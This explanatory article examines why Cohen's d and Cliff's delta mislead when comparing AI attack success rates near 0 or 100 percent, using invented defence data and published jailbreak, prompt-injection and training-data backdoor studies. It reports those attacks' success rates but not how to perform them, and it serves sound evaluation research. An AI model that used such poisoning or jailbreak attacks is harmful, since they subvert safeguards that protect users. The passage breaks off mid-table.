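# Cohen's d and Cliff's delta for comparing attack success rates near 0 or 100 percent

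## Attack success rates and the two effect sizes

Cohen's d and Cliff's delta measure the size of the difference between two groups of measurements. Cohen's d divides the difference between the group means by the spread of values within the groups. Cliff's delta pairs every value in one group with every value in the other and compares how often each group has the higher value. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have borrowed both statistics from psychology, but they work poorly for comparing how well systems resist attack, because attack success rates are often at or very near 0 or 100 percent.

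### Attempts, runs and rates

A robustness comparison runs the same attacks, usually several times, on two systems or on one system with and without a defence, and compares how often the attacks work. The same design can also measure what an attack adds. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 264 prompts on hazardous subjects, first as written and then reworked as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals. The share of unsafe responses rose on average from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, but on three of the eight models the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe responses than the plain prompts. Developers also compare their own products. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

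An attempt is one try at an attack, which a judge (a person, a keyword filter or another model) scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that score 1. Some studies instead report the share of attack goals achieved. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count a goal as a success if any of the allowed attempts at it succeeds, which can greatly change the rate. They calculate that an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts.

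Either way, the rate is an estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate this with a clinical trial in which 65 percent of treated patients and 40 percent of controls survive three years. The doctors want to know about future patients, not just which group did better in the trial. Likewise, a team that measures success rates of 65 and 40 percent for two attacks wants to know the underlying probabilities. If the two tests define success differently, or the judge misreads responses, no statistic computed from the rates will make the comparison valid.

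Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating an experiment gives a somewhat different success rate. A run is one complete repetition of the experiment, normally with its own random seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator), and it yields one success rate. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), which is typical, the researchers regenerated the test data and repeated the whole evaluation under 10 seeds, and the defences ranked in the same order every time. The cost of querying the models ruled out using more seeds. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, gives 10 runs as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable.

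Measured success rates are often saturated, meaning that they sit at or very near 0 or 100 percent. Of the 81 success rates in the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, each measured on 50 goals, 17 are exactly 0 and 4 are exactly 100 percent. Twelve of the zeros come from attacks, and the other five come from requests sent with no attack. Saturation also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported from a February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface with no safeguards on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

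### What a p-value leaves out

After measuring two sets of rates, most researchers first ask whether the difference could be due to chance. A p-value addresses a version of that question by giving the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally easy to attack.

A p-value depends on the number of attempts as well as the size of the difference, so a small p-value can accompany a small difference. Suppose attacks succeed in 51 percent of 100,000 attempts on one system and 50 percent of 100,000 attempts on another. If the attempts are independent, the standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.000008. If attacks instead succeed in 60 of 100 attempts on one system and 40 of 100 on another, the same test gives about 0.005. Ranking the two results by p-value would put the one-point difference ahead of the twenty-point difference,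 only because it was measured with a thousand times as many attempts. Krishnamachari notes in the tutorial that with enough runs, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant, and advises reporting the effect size and its uncertainty first and the test result last.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The simplest for attack success is the rate difference, which is one rate minus the other in percentage points. It is 1 point in the first case above and 20 points in the second. The rate difference is hard to misread, and Krishnamachari prefers effect sizes in natural units like this wherever readers understand the units, using d and delta as supplements that help mainly in comparing across studies.

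However, a rate difference alone doesn't show how much the rates vary from run to run. A four-point difference is large if repeated runs of the same experiment land within a point of each other, but small if they vary by fifteen points. Cohen's d and Cliff's delta both take this variation into account, in quite different ways.

### Cohen's d

In an invented example with success rates well away from 0 and 100 percent, two chatbots, X and Y, each face four runs of 100 attempts with the same attacks. The number of successes in each run is therefore also the percentage.

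- X: 43, 49, 51, 57
- Y: 41, 46, 46, 51

The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are: 50 for X and 46 for Y. The standard deviation measures how far the values typically lie from their own mean. To get it, subtract the mean from each value, square the results, add them up, divide by one less than the number of values, and take the square root:

SD = √[ Σ(value − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

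Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for measuring distances from the sample's own mean, which always lies a little too close to the sample. For X, the distances from the mean are −7, −1, 1 and 7. Their squares sum to 100, and 100/3 is 33.3, so the standard deviation is about 5.8 points. For Y, the distances are −5, 0, 0 and 5, their squares sum to 50, and the standard deviation is about 4.1 points.

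Cohen's d needs a single figure for the spread, so it combines these. The pooled standard deviation is

pooled SD = √[ ((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

which looks worse than it is. The top line just puts the two sums of squares back together, 100 + 50, and the bottom line is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The result is √25, or 5 points. Then

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / pooled SD = (50 − 46) / 5 = 0.8

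The gap between X and Y is 0.8 times the typical variation between runs. Dividing the gap by that variation cancels the percentage points, which is why people use d to compare studies that measured in different units.

A drawback is that d depends on the spread as much as on the gap between the means. If each chatbot's runs lay twice as far from their mean, the means would still be 50 and 46, but the pooled standard deviation would be 10 and d would be 0.4. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes this as an aspect of d that researchers often neglect. For the same gap, a smaller spread gives a larger d, and d can grow without limit as the spread approaches zero.

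The usual reading of d also rests on three assumptions, which Meissel and Yao (2024) list in *Using Cliff’s Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*: the values lie on a proper numerical scale, they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the two groups have about the same spread. Success rates easily meet the first, but the other two are much less likely to hold, especially near 0 or 100 percent.

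### Cliff's delta

Cliff's delta compares the success rate of every run on X with that of every run on Y, sixteen pairs in all, without using means or standard deviations. In the table below, 1 means X's run has the higher rate, −1 means Y's run does, and 0 means a tie.

| | Y: 41 | Y: 46 | Y: 46 | Y: 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 43 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| X: 49 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| X: 51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
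| X: 57 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

X wins 11 pairs and loses 4, with one tie. The formula is

delta = (pairs won − pairs lost) / (n₁ × n₂) = (11 − 4) / 16 = 0.44

Delta is the probability that a random run on X has a higher success rate than a random run on Y, minus the probability of the reverse. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. Its largest possible magnitude is 1, which occurs when every run in one group has a higher success rate than every run in the other.

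In the *Supplementary Material* to a paper on small software engineering experiments, Kitchenham and Madeyski give another reading of delta that many people find easier. Adding 1 to delta and halving the sum gives the probability that the first group comes out ahead, with ties counting half. Here that is 0.72, so if you pick one run on each chatbot at random, the attacks will have done better on X about 72 percent of the time. Kitchenham and Madeyski also warn that the sign depends on the order of the groups. In their example of six values against six, the new technique wins 14 pairs, loses 21 and ties 1, so delta is −0.19. Swapping the groups would make it +0.19, and d changes sign in the same way. In robustness work, it is sensible to put the undefended system first, so that a positive number means the defence helped.

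Delta depends only on the order of the values, so it ignores how far apart they are. Suppose X's best run had reached 97 instead of 57. That run already beat every run on Y, so delta stays at 0.44. Cohen's d barely changes either, falling from 0.80 to 0.78. The mean for X rises to 60 and the gap more than triples, from 4 points to 14, but the one extreme run also raises the pooled standard deviation from 5 to nearly 18. A reader who saw only d and delta would not notice the change.

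The usual reason for preferring Cliff's delta is that the data are skewed or contain outliers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on repeated queries to language models, uses delta as its main effect size. It also reports a version of d that trims extreme values, and puts ordinary d in a footnote with a warning that counts with many zeros make it misleading.

### Small, medium and large

Researchers rarely leave an effect size as a bare number. The customary labels, which ignore the sign, are these:

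| Label | Cohen's d | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | below 0.2 | below 0.147 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.147 to 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.474 |
| Large | 0.8 and above | 0.474 and above |

Cohen proposed the bands for d with behavioural research in mind, in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988). *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* repeats his illustrations. A small effect is about the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and a medium one is "large enough to be visible to the naked eye". Cohen wrote that the labels are relative to the field, and even to the particular research method.

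Some fields have followed Cohen's advice and set their own bands. In NSSE, a survey of student engagement, a d above 0.1 counts as small, above 0.3 as medium and above 0.5 as large for comparisons between groups of students. A d of 0.6, which is medium by Cohen's bands, is therefore large by NSSE's.

The thresholds for delta reached recent papers through a longer chain of citations than those for d. Cliff argued for the statistic in a 1993 article in *Psychological Bulletin*, but the thresholds go back to a 2006 conference paper by Jeanine Romano and colleagues on whether researchers should use Cohen's d on surveys such as NSSE. Software probably helped spread them. Torchiano (2020), in *Efficient Effect Size Computation*, the manual for an R package, credits the thresholds to Romano's paper, and the package returns the matching label with each delta. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label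 Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, cites them as a convention "attributed to" Romano and colleagues and documented by Torchiano. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), on the evaluation of AI models, gives the same thresholds.

Meissel and Yao explain that the thresholds for delta were converted from Cohen's thresholds for d. Cohen's book has a table that gives, for each d, the percentage of the area under two bell curves that does not overlap. For d = 0.5 it is 33 percent, so 0.33 became the start of "medium" for delta.

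This treats delta as the percentage of non-overlap, but the two differ slightly. When both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, the exact relation is delta = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula converts d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into deltas of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, all lower than the customary thresholds. Delta's bands are therefore somewhat stricter, even on ideal data. For example, the chatbots X and Y have a d of 0.8, which only just counts as large, but a delta of 0.44, which counts as medium. Someone who reported only the labels could call the same difference large or medium by choosing the statistic.

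Neither set of bands comes from data on attacks. It seems strange to call an effect "large" when a defence cuts the attack success rate from 50 percent to 46 percent, whatever the spread between runs.

### One defence after another

The following data, also invented, range from no defence to a perfect score. Each condition has five runs of 100 attempts, with the same attacks throughout. Each entry is the number of successes in one run.

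| Condition | Successes in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 | 98 |
| Defence A | 85, 87, 89, 91, 93 | 89 |
| Defence B | 5, 20, 40, 60, 75 | 40 |
| Defence C | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Defence D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Without a defence, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the rates are saturated near 100 percent. Defence A lowers the rate modestly but very consistently, and its highest rate, 93 percent, is below the lowest rate without a defence, 96 percent. Defence B lowers the rate far more on average but is erratic, letting through 5 of 100 attempts in one run and 75 in another. Defences C and D stop nearly every attempt, so their rates are saturated near 0 percent, and they differ by only five successes in 500 attempts.

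Most people would rank the defences by their means and put A last by a wide margin. This example uses five runs per condition so that each comparison has only 25 pairs and can be checked by hand. That is half of Krishnamachari's minimum of ten, which would matter in a real study.

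## Why Cohen's d explodes when the spread vanishes

Judged by Cohen's d, Defence A is better than Defence B. Comparing each of the four defences with no defence gives these values:

| Defence | Gap in means (points) | Pooled SD (points) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2.50 | 3.60 |
| B | 58 | 20.19 | 2.87 |
| C | 97 | 1.32 | 73.3 |
| D | 98 | 1.12 | 87.7 |

Attacks still succeed 89 percent of the time against A and only 40 percent against B. Cohen's d is nevertheless larger for A's nine-point gap than for B's 58-point gap, because success rates vary much less between runs under A. For A, the squared distances from the two means add up to 10 + 40, so the pooled standard deviation is √(50/8), or 2.5 points. For B, they add up to 10 + 3,250, so the pooled standard deviation is about eight times as large.

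All four values are far above 0.8, where Cohen's "large" band starts. The value for C compared directly with D is also far above it, at 1.4, even though the two differ by only five successes in 500 attempts.

The result is even odder when both systems almost always fail. Suppose attacks on one succeed 100 times out of 100 in all five runs, and attacks on the other succeed 99, 99, 99, 99 and 98 times. The means are 100 and 98.8, a gap of 1.2 points. The squared distances from their means add up to 0.8, so the pooled standard deviation is √(0.8/8) = 0.32 points and d is about 3.8, which is higher than the d for Defence B, even though Defence B stopped more than half of all attempts.

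### Dividing by almost nothing

Hold the gap at 9 points and let the pooled standard deviation, s, shrink:

| Pooled SD (points) | d for a 9-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 900 |

Cohen's d has no upper bound. With a gap of 9 points, d exceeds any positive number K once the pooled standard deviation s falls below 9/K. The same argument works for any fixed, nonzero gap, whether 1.2 points or 0.001 points, so d tends to infinity as s tends to 0.

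When both groups have zero spread, s = 0 and d is undefined. If attacks on one system always succeed and attacks on the other always fail, the gap is 100 points and d is 100/0. If attacks on both systems always fail, d is 0/0. Depending on the software, the result may be infinity, an error or a missing value. A dash in a results table could therefore mean the largest possible difference or no difference.

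When only one group has zero spread, d is defined, but the spread in its denominator comes entirely from the other group. Defence D scored 0 in every run, so all the spread behind its d of 87.7 comes from the runs with no defence (96, 97, 98, 99, 100). If those runs had scored 97, 98, 98, 98 and 99, the means would still be 98 and 0, but d would be 196.

### Where the spread goes

The main reason is arithmetic. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p. A success lies 1 − p above the mean and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

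p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1. If the attempts in a run are independent, the success rate over 100 attempts has a standard deviation of 10 × √(p(1 − p)) percentage points:

| True success rate (percent) | Expected SD between runs of 100 attempts (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 |
| 10 or 90 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 99 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 or 99.9 | 0.3 |
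| 0 or 100 | 0 |

More attempts per run would shrink these figures further and raise d, with no change in the systems.

In the example data, the standard deviations for no defence, A and C are 1.6, 3.2 and 1.0 points, close to the 1.4, 3.1 and 1.0 that the formula predicts. The spread in those three conditions is about what chance alone would produce at those success rates, so it isn't separate evidence that a defence is consistent. Defence B has a standard deviation of 28.5 points where chance would produce 4.9, so something about B does vary from run to run.

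As a result, the same gap gives different values of d in different parts of the scale. With runs of 100 attempts and true rates of 51 and 50 percent, d is 0.2. With true rates of 1.1 and 0.1 percent, also one percentage point apart, d is 1.3.

Cohen's d explodes only if the difference between the mean success rates stays large while the spread vanishes. When both systems approach the same end of the scale, the difference shrinks faster than the spread, so d shrinks too. A defence that halves the attack success rate has an underlying d of 5.3 if the rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, 0.6 if it falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, and 0.2 if it falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Enormous values appear when two systems sit at opposite ends of the scale, or when a handful of runs happen to vary less than expected.

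Runs can also agree because nothing in them could vary. Under greedy decoding, a language model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt normally gets the same answer, and five repetitions amount to one measurement. Rerunning a program with the same random seed has the same effect. The spread therefore depends on what changes between repetitions. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested small add-on files for language models, some of them trained on tampered data, and used greedy decoding throughout. The results still varied because Lelle retrained each add-on under three seeds, and the seed determined which examples were tampered with, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Testing one finished add-on three times would have shown almost no spread.

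Finally, the measured spread can be zero by chance. If the true success rate is 99.9 percent and attempts are independent, five runs of 100 attempts will all score 100 percent with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The measured spread will then be exactly zero even though the true spread is not. The probability is 0.37 for ten runs and 0.05 for thirty. This hardly ever happens in the middle of the scale. At a true rate of 50 percent, five runs of 100 attempts all give the same score roughly once in 55,000 experiments.

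### Huge values in published studies

The clearest warning comes from robotics. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, compared two rules for combining laser readings into a map of which places are occupied. They simulated each condition under 15 seeds, used the same seeds for both rules, and calculated d from the differences between matched runs. Four of their nine comparisons show the pattern:

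| Measure | Mean difference (0 to 1 scale) | d, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Map accuracy, one robot | 0.0013 | 13.5 |
| Error of the predicted probabilities, one robot | 0.0056 | 14.9 |
| Map accuracy, three robots | 0.0105 | 6.1 |
| Sharpness of boundaries, three robots | 0.0701 | 6.0 |

The raw difference in the last row is 54 times the one in the first row, but its d is less than half as large. In the first row, the two rules classified 99.25 and 99.12 percent of the map correctly. Ignoring sign, d ranged from 4.6 to 14.9 across all nine comparisons, and the raw differences ranged from about 0.001 to 0.070. When the researchers planned 500 routes on maps made with each rule, both rules gave a usable route in 99.8 percent of cases.

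Berlenko and Krinkin explain the values in their supplement by noting that results from a simulation with fixed seeds can vary far less than the measurements of people Cohen had in mind, which inflates d "without limit". The standard deviations of their paired differences were between 0.0001 and 0.012. Their confidence interval for the first row runs from 8.0 to 19.0, so even with 15 runs, the size of a huge d is very uncertain.

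Other researchers have relied on large values of d even after noticing the inflation. *Rerouting Connection* (2025), a computer-vision comparison of ancient scripts, reports values of d up to 8.36 for similarity scores that can only lie between 0 and 1. It attributes these values partly to real differences in the means and partly to tight clustering on a bounded scale, but still cites them as support for its hypothesis that two of the writing systems are structurally close. The means may well support that hypothesis, but the clustering makes d a poor measure of how strongly they do.

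Studies of attacks on AI models rarely report d, but many report the means and standard deviations needed to calculate it. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which training examples to tamper with. Its tables give the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate over five repetitions for random choice and three for every other method. A reference column gives the rate for a model trained on clean data, which reaches the attacker's target only through ordinary mistakes.

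The ± figures use the n − 1 formula, at least for the three-run methods. Some of them exceed 50 points, which is impossible for percentages if the sum of squares is divided by n. The values of d below assume three runs of the clean model.

| Task and selection method | Tampered model (percent) | Clean model (percent) | Gap (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, random choice | 96.42 ± 7.38 | 8.20 ± 0.46 | 88.2 | 14.6 |
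| Clone detection, similarity-based choice | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 8.20 ± 0.46 | 91.8 | 282 |
| Defect detection, the paper's method, inserted code | 97.32 ± 0.68 | 56.71 ± 0.14 | 40.6 | 82.7 |
| Defect detection, the paper's method, renamed identifiers | 99.73 ± 0.12 | 63.43 ± 5.95 | 36.3 | 8.6 |

In the first two rows, raising the attack success rate by less than four points multiplies d by 19. Even giving the clean model five repetitions instead of three would lower d from 282 to 244.

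The last two rows have similar gaps, but one d is almost ten times the other, mostly because of the clean models. Their rates are 57 and 63 percent, far from either end of the scale, but one set of repetitions happened to agree within a fraction of a point and the other didn't. With three repetitions, a spread of 0.14 points is weak evidence that the true spread is that small.

In another of the clone-detection settings, two selection methods both reach 100.00 ± 0.00. Comparing them with each other gives 0/0.

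In Lelle's results, the spread shrinks sharply as the success rate approaches 100 percent. With 15 tampered examples in the training data, attacks succeeded 31 percent of the time on average over three seeds. With 22 examples, the mean was 69 percent and the reported standard deviation was 22 points. With 23, the mean was 92 percent and the standard deviation was 2 points. Going from 22 to 23 examples widens the gap from the 15-example mean from 38 to 61 points, but raises d from 1.9 to 7.8.

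Those two values needed a correction first. Lelle tested each model on 60 attack prompts, and three scores, each out of 60, with a mean of 0.917 can have a standard deviation of 0.024 only if the calculation divided by n instead of n − 1. Multiplying by √(3/2) converts it to the n − 1 version. Without this correction, d would have been 22 percent too high. Anyone who recalculates d from a published table has to check that the ± is a standard deviation, because mistaking a standard error or a confidence interval for one would change d far more.

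By contrast, the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) worked about half the time. It tampered with training data so that a model would name a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, as its favourite. The mean success rate was 0.51 (variance 0.08) over 32 models trained on tampered data and 0.0025 (variance 0.0004) over 32 models trained on clean data. The pooled standard deviation is √((0.08 + 0.0004)/2) = 0.20, so d is about 2.5.

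The gap in the results of Draganov and colleagues is 51 points, larger than the 41-point gap that produced a d of 83 in the results of Lee and colleagues. But the 32 runs of Draganov and colleagues also varied more, because they covered different models and chosen subjects, and the attack worked much better on some than on others. Repetitions with new seeds would probably have varied less, giving a higher d for the same attack.

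Their tests of defences include a real case like the puzzle of A and B. After a filter removed training examples with unusual word frequencies, the attack still succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, with a variance of 0.068 over 16 runs. After another model paraphrased every example, the attack succeeded 35.9 percent of the time, with a variance of 0.029. Compared with the clean models, d is 3.4 after filtering and 3.6 after paraphrasing. Measured by d, the remaining threat is slightly greater after paraphrasing than after filtering, although paraphrasing cut the success rate by 16 points more.

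*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave in general. Some of its candidate measurements average over so many parameters that they come out nearly the same on every prompt, and dividing even a small gap by such a tiny spread gives a very large d. Nadaf warns that measurements with too little variance are "the ones that manufacture the largest standardized effects". To try to rule out such values in advance, Nadaf requires every headline measurement to vary from one unit to the next "for reasons the measurement is about".

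To enforce the rule, Nadaf divides the standard deviation by the mean and flags any result where this ratio is below one in a million. This catches nearly constant measurements but misses ordinary saturation. In the example data the ratio is 0.016 for no defence and 1.0 for Defence C, so a d of 73 passes easily. The written rule is stricter than this test, since C's runs vary about as much as chance predicts, and chance is hardly a reason related to what is being measured. Nadaf also reports d but bases no conclusion on it.

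### Repairs that don't repair it

Statisticians have proposed many versions of d, most of which address a real flaw. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes the two best known, Hedges' g and Glass's delta (unrelated to Cliff's delta). Both still divide the difference in means by a standard deviation. The table applies both to the four defences, along with a cruder fix that adds one percentage point to the pooled standard deviation.

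| Defence | Cohen's d | Hedges' g | Glass's delta | One point added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.60 | 3.25 | 5.69 | 2.57 |
| B | 2.87 | 2.60 | 36.7 | 2.74 |
| C | 73.3 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 41.8 |
| D | 87.7 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 46.3 |

Hedges' g corrects for small samples. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, explains that the standard deviation of a small sample tends to fall below the true one, which makes d too large. The usual correction multiplies d by about

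1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)

With five runs per group, the correction factor is 1 − 3/31, or 0.90. It depends only on the number of runs, so it lowers every value by about a tenth, whether the spread is small by luck or because the rates are saturated. A still outranks B, and D is still at 79.

Glass's delta divides by the standard deviation of the control group only, here the runs with no defence. It puts the defences in the right order because every gap is divided by the same 1.58 points, but the rate differences alone give the same order. The size of each delta still depends on how much five undefended runs happened to vary. If the undefended system fails every time, its standard deviation is 0 and Glass's delta is undefined for every defence. Using the defended group's standard deviation instead would leave D undefined and put A above B again.

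Another approach doesn't assume that the two groups have the same spread. Vandekar, Tao and Blume (2019), in *A Robust Effect Size Index*, show that the pooled version of d can be biased when the spreads differ, and propose an index that keeps the two variances separate:

S = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(SD₁²/π₁ + SD₂²/π₀)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of observations in each group. The index is useful when the groups differ in size as well as spread. But robustness tests usually have equal numbers of runs in each group, so both shares are ½ and the denominator is twice the pooled standard deviation. S is then half of d, which gives 1.8 for A, 1.4 for B, 36.7 for C and 43.8 for D. Vandekar and colleagues also halve Cohen's thresholds, so the labels stay the same.

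Paired d, the version that Berlenko and Krinkin used, divides the mean difference between matched runs by the standard deviation of those differences. It suits experiments in which both systems face the same prompts or seeds because it removes the variation they share, but this also shrinks the denominator. If the runs of A and no defence were paired in the order listed, the differences would be 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7, and d would rise from 3.6 to 5.7. If they were paired in reverse order, highest with lowest, d would be 1.9. If a defence prevented exactly nine successes in every run, the differences would have no spread and paired d would be undefined, even if the success rates varied widely.

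Trimming makes saturation worse. A trimmed d discards or pulls in the extreme values of each group, which protects it from occasional outliers. In the earlier comparison of 100 in every run with 99, 99, 99, 99 and 98, only the 98 gave the second group any spread. Removing the highest and lowest run from each group leaves three 100s and three 99s. Neither group then has any spread, so calculating d, which was 3.8 before trimming, means dividing by zero.

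The last option is to add a small constant to the denominator so that it can never be zero. This keeps d defined, but when both groups have zero spread, d equals the gap divided by the constant, so its size depends on the constant chosen. A 100-point gap gives a d of 100 with a constant of one point and 1,000 with a constant of a tenth of a point. A constant of a millionth of a point, small enough not to disturb ordinary results, gives 100 million.

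The choice of constant can also change the ranking. Defence A has the higher value if the constant is below about 0.75 points, and B does if it is larger. A researcher could justify a particular constant by stating how much variation between runs would matter in practice, but it would then be simpler to judge the gap in percentage points directly.

### Does a huge d report something true?

A defender of d could reply that these huge values are correct, because d measures the gap relative to the variation between runs, and here the gap is many times larger than that variation. A d of 73 for Defence C indicates that the next run with C will almost certainly have far fewer successes than the next run without it. In the robot maps, the more accurate rule won in all 15 simulations, so the difference of 0.0013 was highly repeatable, and the large d reflects that. This is useful for planning a follow-up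 experiment, because a few runs are enough to detect the difference.

This reply is right about what d measures, and it explains why the values look absurd only to readers who expect d to measure the size of an improvement. It is a weaker argument for using d to compare systems, because d reflects the repeatability of whatever the experimenter repeated. When a fixed model answers the same prompts under greedy decoding, a huge d shows that the computer gives the same output each time. It doesn't show that the defence would hold up against new prompts.

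A's repeatability doesn't justify ranking it above B either. A company might reasonably worry about how erratic B is, but attacks succeeded 75 times in B's worst run and 85 times in A's best, so B did better than A even in its worst run.

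## Why Cliff's delta stops at one

Cliff's delta gives all four defences the same score when each is compared with no defence, so it doesn't rank Defence A above or below Defence B. The table below shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between each undefended run and each run with Defence A.

| | A: 85 | A: 87 | A: 89 | A: 91 | A: 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence: 96 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
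| No defence: 97 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| No defence: 98 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| No defence: 99 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| No defence: 100 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The undefended system has the higher rate in all 25 pairs, so delta is (25 − 0)/25 = 1. The rate difference is the average of the 25 margins, which is 9 points. Delta is also an average over the pairs, but it first replaces each margin with 1, 0 or −1.

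The tables for B, C and D have larger margins but the same signs:

| Defence | Pairs won | Smallest margin (points) | Largest margin (points) | Average margin (points) | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 25 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 25 of 25 | 21 | 95 | 58 | 1 |
| C | 25 of 25 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 1 |
| D | 25 of 25 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 1 |

This is complete separation, in which every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. Delta reaches its maximum as soon as the two groups stop overlapping, so widening the gap between them does not change it. A defence that let through exactly 95 of 100 attempts in every run would also have a delta of 1.

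Comparing the defences directly helps a little. A's runs all have higher success rates than B's, and B's all have higher rates than C's, so delta is 1 for both comparisons and the three defences are in the right order. But delta is the same for both even though A and B are 49 points apart and B and C are 39 apart. Three of C's runs have higher rates than all five of D's, and the other two tie with them. Delta is therefore 15/25, or 0.6, which is large by the customary bands, although C let through only five more attacks than D in 500 attempts.

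### Order without distance

People often choose delta because it ignores the distance between values. Nadaf points out that delta stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the values in order, and uses it for AI judge scores that take only a few round values. On such a scale, nobody knows whether the step from 20 to 30 means as much as the step from 70 to 80, so it makes sense to use only the order.

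A difference of ten percentage points means ten more successful attacks per hundred attempts anywhere on the scale, so Cliff's delta loses information by ignoring how far apart success rates are.

Transforming the rates before calculating delta rarely brings it back. Squaring every success rate, for example, changes all the margins but none of the signs. Only a transformation that changes which values count as different can move delta away from 1. One way to do this is to count a pair as won only if the margin reaches some minimum, and as a tie otherwise:

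| Minimum margin | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 points | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 points | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

These values are easy to interpret. If you pick one undefended run and one run with Defence A at random, there is a 44 percent chance that the defended run is at least 10 points lower. But B and C score the same with a 10-point minimum, and A scores zero if the minimum is 50 points. Anyone who uses this version has to choose the minimum before seeing the results, because it largely determines how effective a defence looks.

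### The same number under other names

Several well-known statistics contain the same information as delta, so switching to one of them doesn't help. The Mann-Whitney U is the number of pairs that the first group wins, with each tie counting half. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney A, the probability that the first group comes out ahead. Then

delta = 2A − 1 = 2U / (n₁ × n₂) − 1

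*rd-spiral* (Herho, Anwar and Suwarman, 2025), a software library for simulating chemical patterns, uses this formula to calculate delta from U. *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (Newcombe, 2006) recommends U divided by the number of pairs as a general effect size. The statistics program StatsDirect reports this ratio as theta.

| Comparison | U | A | Delta |
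|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots X and Y | 11.5 of 16 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Defences C and D | 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No defence and Defence A | 25 of 25 | 1 | 1 |
| No defence and Defence D | 25 of 25 | 1 | 1 |

A also equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score sorts cases into two classes. Suppose someone sees only a run's success rate and has to guess whether a defence was on. They pick a cutoff and guess "no defence" for every run above it. For each possible cutoff, the ROC curve plots the share of undefended runs they identify correctly against the share of defended runs they get wrong. An area of 1 means that some cutoff sorts every run correctly.

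A perfect cutoff must lie between 93 and 96 percent for Defence A, but can lie anywhere between 0 and 96 percent for Defence D. The area is 1 in both cases because a perfect cutoff exists, however wide the range.

### How quickly delta runs out

Cliff's delta becomes much less sensitive to further differences between groups well before it reaches 1. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the formula delta = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1 gives the second and third columns below. The last column gives the probability that five runs from each distribution will be completely separated.

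| Cohen's d | Delta | Pairs in the wrong order (percent) | Complete separation with five runs per group (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 29 | 5 |
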